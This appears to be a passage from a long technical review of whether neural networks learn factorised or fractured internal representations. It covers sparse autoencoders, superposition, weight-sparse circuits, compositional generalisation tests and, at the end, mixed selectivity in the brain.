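Kumar and colleagues' best-known example from a language model is GPT-3, released in 2020. In all three trials, it correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten instead of nine for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that GPT-3 had different mechanisms for adding different objects. But a single adding mechanism would make the same error if it received the wrong numbers from the sentence about animals, so the wrong answers alone don't prove duplication.

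GPT-4 answers correctly whatever the objects are, and the paper acknowledges that such signs can fade or disappear as models grow. It adds that a large model could still be fractured inside, like the trained network whose skull image looks perfect. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour, because inconsistent answers support it while consistent ones don't count against it.

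Newer models have also given inconsistent answers. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed when Kumar and colleagues asked it to do the same with words in a sentence. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. But they also point to orderly internal representations of days of the week and colours. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of data and fractured ones of topics with little.

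Kumar and colleagues predict that if large models are fractured, they will show "a clumsiness in grappling with novel material" at the borders of human knowledge, where there is little training data.

Mathematics provided a demanding test in 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification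 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

No training text contained this proof. Finding it required applying ideas from a simpler setting to a much harder one, which fractured knowledge should make difficult. Alpöge chose the overall approach but credits Claude with pulling far ahead in the final stages. The proof contradicts any prediction that large models can't do original work at the frontier.

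The proof is weaker evidence about Claude's internal mechanisms. The problem was unsolved, but there was plenty of data on the surrounding field because mathematicians have written about prime numbers for centuries. A computer can also check each step, so a system can make many clumsy attempts and keep the ones that work. Claude could therefore have duplicated mechanisms and still succeed. But in that case, fracture would mainly increase the data, computation and failed attempts needed, rather than set a fixed limit on what a network can discover. The modular division results fit this milder view of fracture, since ordinary training solved the task but took twelve times as many steps.

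### Orderly activity and duplicated mechanisms

Shai and colleagues' transformers learned nearly separate subspaces for five hidden factors, while the skull network couldn't even represent left–right symmetry in one place. These results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions of activity and compared the angles between subspaces. Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights to see which parts of the output moved together.

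A network can have orderly activity even if its mechanisms are duplicated. Suppose it tracks two switches, A and B, in perpendicular subspaces. It might update its estimate of A with one set of weights when B is probably on and another set when B is probably off. If both sets calculate the right answer, the activity is exactly the same as in a network with one shared mechanism, so we couldn't distinguish the two networks by counting dimensions. The difference would appear only if someone altered one set of weights and found that predictions about A went wrong in some contexts but not others.

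Different measurements can't be the whole explanation, though, because the neurons' pictures also record activity, and they were disorderly in the trained skull network. The training data also differed. The transformers were trained on each factor in combination with many values of the other four, so storing every combination separately would have required many more dimensions. The skull has only two halves, and a network can store both separately without using much capacity. This suggests that gradient descent tends to share a mechanism when the data offer many opportunities to reuse it, and often duplicates it when they don't. Modular division is consistent with this, although the shared solution took a long time to appear there.

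The findings on network width are harder to reconcile. Do and colleagues' theory implies that organised solutions become vanishingly rare as networks get wider, but Shai and colleagues' transformers stayed close to the factorised prediction even with 480 dimensions. Do and colleagues tested only plain layered networks, and their theory concerns which neurons are connected rather than the directions along which activity varies. A wide transformer might therefore meet the subspace definition of factorisation without meeting Do and colleagues' definition.

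Applying both kinds of measurement to the same network would help settle the question. Researchers could vary the weights of the five-factor transformers and check whether each change affects predictions about only one factor. They could also train a picture network on thousands of symmetrical faces, hide the right half of some of them during training, and see whether it draws the missing halves correctly. The network should succeed if it has learned symmetry as a single mechanism, but if it has learned each side separately, it would have no basis for drawing the missing halves.

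## What interpretability finds in large language models

Researchers have no list of the factors behind ordinary text, so to find out whether a large language model separates them, they have to infer the factors from the model's activity. This is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into the algorithms they use. Much of the field starts from an assumption about how models store concepts.

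### Directions and superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and a model's activity for a text x is a weighted sum of these directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

If a₁ is the direction for tennis, z₁(x) is high for a report from Wimbledon and zero for a recipe. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the hypothesis also implies that a linear readout can recover each concept's value. The hypothesis resembles the subspace definition of factorisation with one dimension per concept, except that the directions don't have to be orthogonal.

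A large model can't give every concept its own perpendicular direction. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and text involves far more concepts than that. Superposition is a proposed explanation of how models handle this limit. A model would store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which relies on only a few features being active at once.

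Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Their directions can point 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. When only feature 1 is active, the activity is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readings are correct. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the activity is zero.

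If each feature is independently active in 5% of inputs, two or more are active together in only 0.7% of inputs, so the model gains a third feature with only rare errors. The arrangement is useless if each feature is active half the time, because two or more are then active together in half of all inputs.

Interference is weaker in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.016, instead of 0.5. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, if the number active at once stays fixed.

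### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model's activity is a sum of a few directions from a long list, it might be possible to recover the list. Researchers run text through the model, record the activity h at one layer for millions of tokens, and train a sparse autoencoder on the recordings:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on active features)

The list z has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than h. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing h, and the second penalises using many features at once. A common variant, TopK, enforces sparsity by keeping only the k largest entries of z. Researchers, or more often a language model, then read the texts that activate each feature and write a label for it.

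A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature is real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produced features with plausible labels.

The features are the model's own factors only if the model's activity is a sparse sum of fixed directions and the factors sometimes occur separately in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The dictionary must also be large enough, the number of active features must suit the data, and training must come close to the best solution.

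There must also be only one best solution, and Peng and colleagues proved that there is under certain conditions. Suppose each input needs at most K of the M directions, the inputs cover every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths, and any 2K directions are linearly independent by a safe margin. Then no other dictionary that meets the same independence condition can describe the activity exactly with fewer features per input, and any smaller one needs at least 2K features for some inputs. The three directions in the plane meet the independence condition if only one feature is active at a time, because any two of them are independent.

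If real models met all these requirements, separate training runs would produce nearly the same dictionary.

### Dictionaries that change

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Runs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

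Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between training runs with smaller dictionaries on an older model. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

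Removing stable features damaged both the reconstructed activity and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to track the surface wording of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore attribute much of the instability to each run learning different directions within a shared subspace, rather than to noise. But by their measure this subspace spans about 60% of the available dimensions, so even unrelated sets of directions would overlap considerably.

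More training data makes dictionaries more reproducible, but accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to whether more data would change the features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on up to 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference. Yet with one type of autoencoder, only 2% of features closely matched a reference feature after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Looser matches were common but could be misleading. In one example, the closest match to a feature for the word "average" was a feature for mathematical formatting.

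The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. In feature splitting, a single general feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary. In absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to some of its cases because more specific features respond to them instead.

Peng and colleagues explain both with a model that has one direction for pets in general, one specific to dogs and one specific to cats. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a blend that responds to every pet. With room for two, the best features to learn are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature responds to pets in general. With room for three, the dictionary can learn all three directions separately. They saw this pattern with prefixes. The table gives the share of examples with each two-letter prefix that activated the best feature for the prefix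 "a".

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest one. At least in this case, the splitting came from too tight a limit on active features, not from the model itself.

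### Concepts on curves

Some concepts don't fit single directions. Bhalla and colleagues recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activity on sentences that varied mainly in one quantity, such as a date, a temperature or a colour. The activity lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week, for example, formed a loop. The model's output also depended on these shapes. When the researchers moved the activity gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

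A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features that together reconstruct every point on it, or it can tile the curve, with different features covering different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder and found a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant features each covered a portion of the curve. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

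Tiling could explain some of the instability between runs. Suppose the plane from the earlier example contains one circular concept, such as hue, instead of three separate features. The same three directions can rebuild any point on the circle, using at most two at a time. The point at 60 degrees is still a₁ + a₂, but it now represents a single hue halfway between two others, rather than features 1 and 2 both being active.

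The three directions rebuild the circle equally well if they are all rotated by 60 degrees. One training run could therefore learn the original directions and another the rotated ones. Both would describe the plane perfectly, but they would share no features, because the closest pairs of directions have a cosine of only 0.5. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding of unstable directions in a stable subspace. It may not explain most of their cases, though, because there is no obvious reason for word fragments and punctuation to lie on smooth curves.

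To find which features belong to the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround until someone develops tools to find curved shapes directly.

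A single factor can also occupy more than one subspace. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a robot-control network represented the robot's distance from an object along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for the approach and one for the last 15 centimetres.

### The case for a fixed set of features

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries would vary in many of these ways even if a model had a fixed set of features. Under their recovery principle, a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones.

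They compare this to building a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Once trees and pavements sometimes appear apart, having a word for each is more efficient.

The principle predicts that dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different data, will share their common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Directions from principal component analysis mostly had no matches across collections,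 and the share that matched was never more than 15%.

This is good evidence for a core of common features that doesn't depend on the details of training. The evidence for a complete list is much weaker. Many features had no match, and the theorem guarantees recovery of only a share of the dictionary that shrinks as the dictionary grows, although simulations did better. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for the two models, only about 11,000 of 131,072 features, or 8%, were active on closely matching sets of texts. They have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, where Gerasimov and Ghosh found much of the instability.

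Curved concepts are a further difficulty. Peng and colleagues suggest that curves can arise from ordinary features whose strengths are correlated, and they found small groups of features that trace out dates and colours. But their uniqueness theorem requires any 2K feature directions to be linearly independent, where K is the maximum number of features active at once. If the autoencoder rebuilds a circle with two active features at a time, any four directions must be independent, which is impossible if three of them lie in the same plane. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing the circle into features over another. Researchers have so far found many features that recur, but no unique list of a model's parts.

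### Circuits in ordinary neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because individual neurons looked uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, after their activations had been mixed into the residual stream. A transformer's feedforward layer applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status, but the mixing removes it.

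Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the most important ones, and froze the rest at their average values. If the model's behaviour was preserved, the neurons they kept counted as a circuit for the task. Measuring before the mixing step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's contribution, about 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons reproduced its choices almost perfectly. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

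They also traced how the model answers a two-step question: what is the capital of the state that contains Dallas? From 257 important neurons they picked out 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, but changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

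So the model identifies the state and names its capital at least partly in separate places, and researchers can see this without training a second network. But the neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily each have a single meaning. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The same neurons may have quite different roles in other tasks.

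### Separate features and separate mechanisms

According to an article in Transformer Circuits Thread, features that share a small space would still have unwanted connections, called interference weights, even if researchers had a perfect list of features.

The three directions in the plane show how these arise. A unit that should respond only to feature 1 reads the activity along a₁, so its effective weights from the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If features 1 and 2 never occur together, the connection from feature 2 does no harm, because the ReLU sets the negative response to zero. Yet anyone who examined the weights would see a strong link between the two features, and an input that combined them for the first time would make the unit respond at half strength.

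One way to avoid such connections is to train a model in which most weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until about one in a thousand was still nonzero in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task, again freezing everything else at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

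The circuit for closing a string of text has nine connections, few enough to describe in full. Python requires the closing quotation mark to match the opening one. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit treats the mark's position and type as separate factors and handles each with a different mechanism.

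A second circuit, which tracks whether one list is inside another, averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests they may use a similar mechanism.

These circuits come from small models, and the researchers picked simple-looking ones to examine closely. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Training and running such models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal ability, so the method is impractical for the largest systems.

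*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruning method can find circuits the original model does not use. The method favours small circuits that get the right answers, and a set of neurons can meet both criteria without working the way the full model does.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose tasks in advance. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. In one case, the rule picked out text around words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. A weight passed if the first restoration recovered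 at least 75% of the weight's effect on the model's accuracy and the second recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on new text and apply to no more than half of it.

| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
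| Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, and the sparse one had over six times as many weights with a clear, specific role as the dense one. Single weights in dense models have such small effects that it is hard to measure where they matter, which may explain part of the gap.

The low scores for dense models don't prove that their mechanisms are tangled, because a test of single weights would miss an orderly mechanism spread over thousands of them. A dense model could spread a mechanism this way, just as a rotated code spreads one factor over several units. Other researchers are trying to break a model's weights into larger components that each do one job. Until such a method works on large models, their separable features are evidence of factorised activity, but not of factorised mechanisms.

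## Whether factorised codes handle new combinations

Factorisation matters to the sceptical argument because it is supposed to let a system cope with familiar parts in new arrangements. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, and they test for it by leaving some combinations out of the training data. With the nine coloured shapes, the split might look like this:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
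|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | Test |
| Green | Test | Training | Training |
| Blue | Training | Test | Training |

The researchers train the network on every colour and every shape, but never on a red triangle, a green square or a blue circle. They then ask it to name the colour and shape of a red triangle, or to draw one.

A factorised code has an advantage in the naming task when red triangles are left out of training. A linear readout that learns to detect red from the six-unit code puts its positive weight on the "red" unit, which is also active for a red triangle. In the joint code, the red-triangle unit is never active during training, so gradient descent never adjusts its weight, and the readout's answer for a red triangle is no better than a guess. This argument does not apply directly to drawing, because several more layers have to turn the code into pixels.

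### Perfect factors that did not help

In some of the first systematic tests, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs to reproduce images from dSprites and from 3D Shapes, a set of images of coloured objects in a room.

An easy test on dSprites divided each of the five factors into three bands, which gives 243 combinations, and left one out of training. The missing combination was small ellipses in the bottom-right corner within a certain range of rotations. A harder test left out every picture with a square in the right half. The training pictures still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

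Every model passed the easy test and failed the hard one, regardless of how disentangled its code was. Passing the easy test is weak evidence of compositional generalisation, because the training data contained many pictures almost identical to the ones left out.

Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors. This decoder had lower error than the complete models, but it still couldn't draw a square on the right. Complete models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

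Redrawing a picture might do little to make a network learn how to combine factors, so the researchers designed a task that required it. The network received two pictures and an instruction, such as "redraw the first picture with the shape from the second". In the hard test, it learned a fairly disentangled code without a raised β, scoring 0.71 out of 1 for disentanglement. But its error, measured as negative log-likelihood, rose from 50 on training combinations to 346 on the missing ones. In the easy test, the error on missing combinations was only 14.

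These were small models, but the decoder failed despite starting with perfect factors. The problem therefore had to lie in how the later layers used those factors, rather than in the weak disentanglement methods of the time.

### How later layers remix the factors

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of failure through the network mentioned earlier, which takes separate x and y inputs and draws a blurry spot at those coordinates on a 28 by 28 pixel grid. The training images included every x value and every y value, but no pairs that fell inside a square in the middle of the grid.

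When the requested spot was inside the square, the network usually drew several spots elsewhere, some at the requested x value and others at the requested y value. The network was blending pictures it had memorised. Its output was close to the sum of two others, one for the requested x with an average of the training y inputs, and one for the requested y with an average of the training x inputs.

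The same failure occurred when only one factor varied. A network trained to draw a handwritten 4 at every rotation except those between 160 and 200 degrees produced the missing rotations by fading between the images at either end of that range. The failure therefore reflects a general tendency to blend training examples as well as a difficulty with combinations.

Liang and colleagues then measured how well each layer kept the coordinates apart. Let g_xx and g_yy be the squared sizes of the changes in a layer's activity when x or y moves slightly, and let g_xy be the dot product of the two changes. Their score is

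factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

The score equals 1 when the changes are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are identical. It declined through the layers, and in the unseen region the layers also stretched and squeezed the space of positions unevenly. The task doesn't require this decline. A correct picture of a round spot would score 1, because moving the spot sideways and moving it up change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

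The researchers found two ways to restore generalisation. One gave each x value and each y value its own grid of weights, the same size as the picture. This network still failed without further constraints, but succeeded when a penalty favoured grids built from a few simple row and column patterns with even values. The grids then turned into stripes, vertical for x and horizontal for y. Most of the improvement came from the preference for even values, although both parts of the penalty together worked best. This preference almost specifies a stripe in advance, so the experiment shows that a suitable bias can restore generalisation, but not that a network would acquire that bias from ordinary training.

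The other remedy changed the training data rather than the decoder. Some training pictures showed a whole stripe for one coordinate, with the other input set to a value meaning "none". A network trained only on stripes responded to a new pair of coordinates with a plus sign, the sum of a vertical and a horizontal stripe. When the training also included some spots outside the missing region, the network drew proper spots inside it.

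Training on stripes as well as spots also reduced the amount of data needed. For pictures N pixels wide, the number of training examples a network needed to place 90% of its spots correctly grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, so doubling the width required eight times as much data. With stripes and spots, the number grew in proportion to N. About 2N stripes and 7N spots were enough, or some 250 pictures for a width of 28.

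Stripes may help partly because they pass through pixels deep inside the missing region. Those pixels are dark in every training picture of a spot, so the spot pictures do little to train the network to light them. This can't be the full explanation, because the penalty on the weight grids worked without stripes in the data. With either method, the network learned to draw each coordinate separately before combining them.

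### Variety in the training data

Ordinary networks can also learn to recognise new combinations if their data are varied enough. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on grids like the one above and controlled the number of values per factor and the number of combinations in which each value appeared. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved with more values and more combinations, but not with more pictures of the same combinations.

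With little variety, the classifiers relied on accidental features of the data. With more variety, they learned to tell the factors apart, but their codes were not yet additive. Additive codes, in which the pattern for a red triangle is the sum of a part for red and a part for triangle, appeared only when variety was high.

An additive code makes new combinations cheap to learn. In the grid above, each value appears in just two training combinations, yet they determine the pattern for a red triangle exactly:

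(red + circle) − (green + circle) + (green + triangle) = red + triangle

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value can be enough for perfect generalisation if the code is additive. The training combinations must be linked, as they are here. If red and green appeared only with squares and circles, and blue and yellow only with triangles and stars, adding and subtracting the codes for those combinations could not give the code for a red triangle.

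Large image collections cover far fewer of the possible combinations than this suggests. In LAION-400M, a widely used set of 400 million captioned images, most pairs of common adjectives and nouns, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent. The researchers also favoured their classifiers, for example by choosing the version of each that was most accurate on the test combinations. This makes the failures convincing, but the reported success rates may be too high.

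### What a linear readout requires

These results show that an additive code can help. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked whether a network could generalise without one. They considered a fixed encoder, which turns each picture into a vector, and linear readouts that learn to name each factor's value from that vector. They set three requirements:

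- **Divisibility:** the readouts can give every combination of values its own region of the space.
- **Transferability:** after learning from any permitted training set, the readouts name every factor correctly for every combination, including the unseen ones.
- **Stability:** readouts that learned from different permitted training sets assign the same probabilities to the same picture.

Divisibility alone sets a minimum number of dimensions for a code. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are not enough. In general, the code needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors, however many values each factor has.

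The main theorem covers factors with two values each. The training set must contain either one more than half of all the combinations, or one starting combination and every combination that differs from it in a single factor. With ten factors, there are 1,024 combinations, so the first kind of training set contains 513 and the second contains 11. If all three requirements hold and gradient descent trains the readouts with the standard classification loss, the code must be additive, and the directions for different factors must be orthogonal.

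The proof is easiest to follow with two colours and two shapes, where a permitted training set is any three of the four combinations. Gradient descent finds the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two classes. If the training set contains both red objects but only the blue square, the blue square must lie on the edge of the margin because it is the only blue example. Each of the four objects is the only example of its colour in some training set, and stability requires the colour boundary to be the same for every training set. All four objects therefore lie on the margin's edges, so changing an object's shape doesn't affect its colour score. The same reasoning applies to the shape boundary.

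The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. When the blue square is the only blue example, this line runs from it to the nearest point between the red square and the red circle. When the red square is the only red example, the line runs to it from the nearest point between the blue square and the blue circle. Stability makes these two steps from blue to red identical. The first can only move the shape score towards "circle", and the second can only move it towards "square", so neither changes it. The shortest line from the blue square therefore ends at the red square. By the same argument, an identical step leads from the blue circle to the red circle, so the code is additive. Since changing the shape doesn't alter the colour score, the shape step is perpendicular to the colour step.

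An example shows why orthogonality matters. Suppose the colour step is (1, 0) and the shape step is (0.71, 0.71), at 45 degrees to it:

- blue circle: (0, 0)
- red circle: (1, 0)
- blue square: (0.71, 0.71)
- red square: (1.71, 0.71)

This code is perfectly additive, but a widest-margin readout trained without the blue square misclassifies it. The boundary between red and blue is then the vertical line at 0.5, which puts the blue square on the red side. If the shape step were (0, 1), the blue square would be at (0, 1) and the readout would classify it correctly. A program that used the additive structure could calculate the missing point and draw a better boundary, but standard training doesn't do this.

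Small overlaps are less harmful. If the two steps have equal length, this error occurs only when the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.5. The slight overlaps in superposition can therefore leave the answers correct, though they change the readout's confidence.

Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse for two-valued factors. If the code is additive and its directions are orthogonal, standard training on any permitted set generalises to every combination.

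### How close image models come

The theorem describes an ideal, so the researchers measured how close real image models come to it. They tested models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match pictures with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from pictures alone. The test images were computer-generated animals, photographs of a robot arm, and images from dSprites.

To find the part of the code for a value such as red, researchers averaged a model's vectors for all the red objects. They then measured how well sums of these parts reproduced the vector for each picture. The trained models had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. The trained models' codes are partly additive, but much of the variation depends on particular combinations of values or on something else.

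Directions for different factors had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Directions for values of the same factor were much more alike, at 0.53 to 0.55. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average only about 0.03, so directions for different factors still overlapped more than expected by chance.

The researchers then trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with more additive codes were more accurate on all three sets of images. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where most models were near perfect.

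This is a correlation among existing models, which also differ in size and training data, so something else could explain why the better models have both a more additive code and higher accuracy. The two measures are also linked, because the researchers calculated R² only within the directions the readouts used. A stronger test would make one model's code more or less additive and leave everything else unchanged.

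The "unseen" combinations were new to the readouts, but the encoders' own training data may have included many of them. A further test used images of unusual adjective-noun pairings, which are unlikely to have appeared in the encoders' training captions. It used the models' own text encoders instead of newly trained readouts. The more additive models were again more accurate.

### Where the code has to be factorised

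The failures in drawing are compatible with the theorem about naming because the two concern different parts of a network. The theorem applies to the layer that feeds a linear readout. In the spot-drawing network, the factorised layer was the input, and a linear readout there could have recovered both coordinates of an unseen pair. But no linear step can draw the spot from that layer. Adding a vertical stripe for x to a horizontal stripe for y gives a plus sign, whereas a spot is bright only where the stripes cross. Later layers must therefore combine the coordinates nonlinearly, and they are trained to do so only on the pairs in the training data.

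Whether separate factors help therefore depends on how much they interact in the output. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) identifies interacting factors as the hard case, citing later work by Montero's group in which models found the right factors but could not combine them. A square on the right is such a case, because shape and position jointly determine which pixels are white. A factorised code supplies the factors, but the network also needs a mechanism that combines them in the same way everywhere, as the second premise of the sceptical argument requires.

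Different readouts also need different kinds of factorisation. The method in *Independent Density Estimation* (2025), which assumes disentangled inputs, was 100% accurate at choosing the object that matched a description on new combinations. Its accuracy fell as the inputs were rotated towards 45 degrees, then recovered between 45 and 90 degrees. A 90-degree rotation only swaps the units in each pair and reverses one sign, so each unit follows a single factor again. Rotation by any angle would not affect the linear readouts in the theorem, because it preserves every distance and therefore every margin.

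### The assumption to question

Stability is the most questionable assumption in the argument that compositional generalisation requires an additive code. Linear readouts are hard to object to, since most image classifiers end in one, and transferability is a strict form of compositional generalisation itself. Stability requires a system to produce identical probabilities after every permitted round of training, but a system can give correct answers even if its probabilities vary.

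A code that is not exactly additive can still handle new combinations. For example, a code might place the blue circle at (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the blue square at (0, 1) and the red square at (1.2, 1.1), whereas an additive code would place the red square at (1, 1). If any one of these objects is left out of training, the widest-margin boundaries for colour and shape still classify it correctly. The departure from additivity changes only the distances from the boundaries, and therefore the probabilities.

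Uselis and colleagues give more extreme examples in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly although the code's R² is as low as 0.32. These examples show that such readouts exist, but not that training on a few combinations would find them. They also acknowledge that exact stability is an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions. Until we know how much instability a given departure from additivity causes, we can't tell from the theorem whether an R² of 0.5 is a serious defect or close enough.

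Another weakness of the theorem is that it assumes a fixed encoder, whereas in practice a network learns its encoder and its readouts from the same limited data. In the 2025 experiments, additive codes appeared only when those data were varied. The theorem, under its assumptions, specifies the code that a successful network must have, but not whether training will produce that code. It also covers only naming the factors in a picture, so a code could satisfy all three requirements and still face the binding problem.

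## Factorised and mixed codes in the brain, and what produces them

The sceptical argument contrasts artificial networks with brains, which supposedly do factorise the world. In the strictest version of this premise, each neuron responds to a single factor. Some neurons fit this description, such as cells in the visual cortex that respond to the orientation of an edge and grid cells that track an animal's position, but many others respond to several factors at once.

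### Neurons with mixed selectivity

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, drew attention to neurons with mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to a mixture of several aspects of a task. These neurons were in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps to plan and control behaviour.

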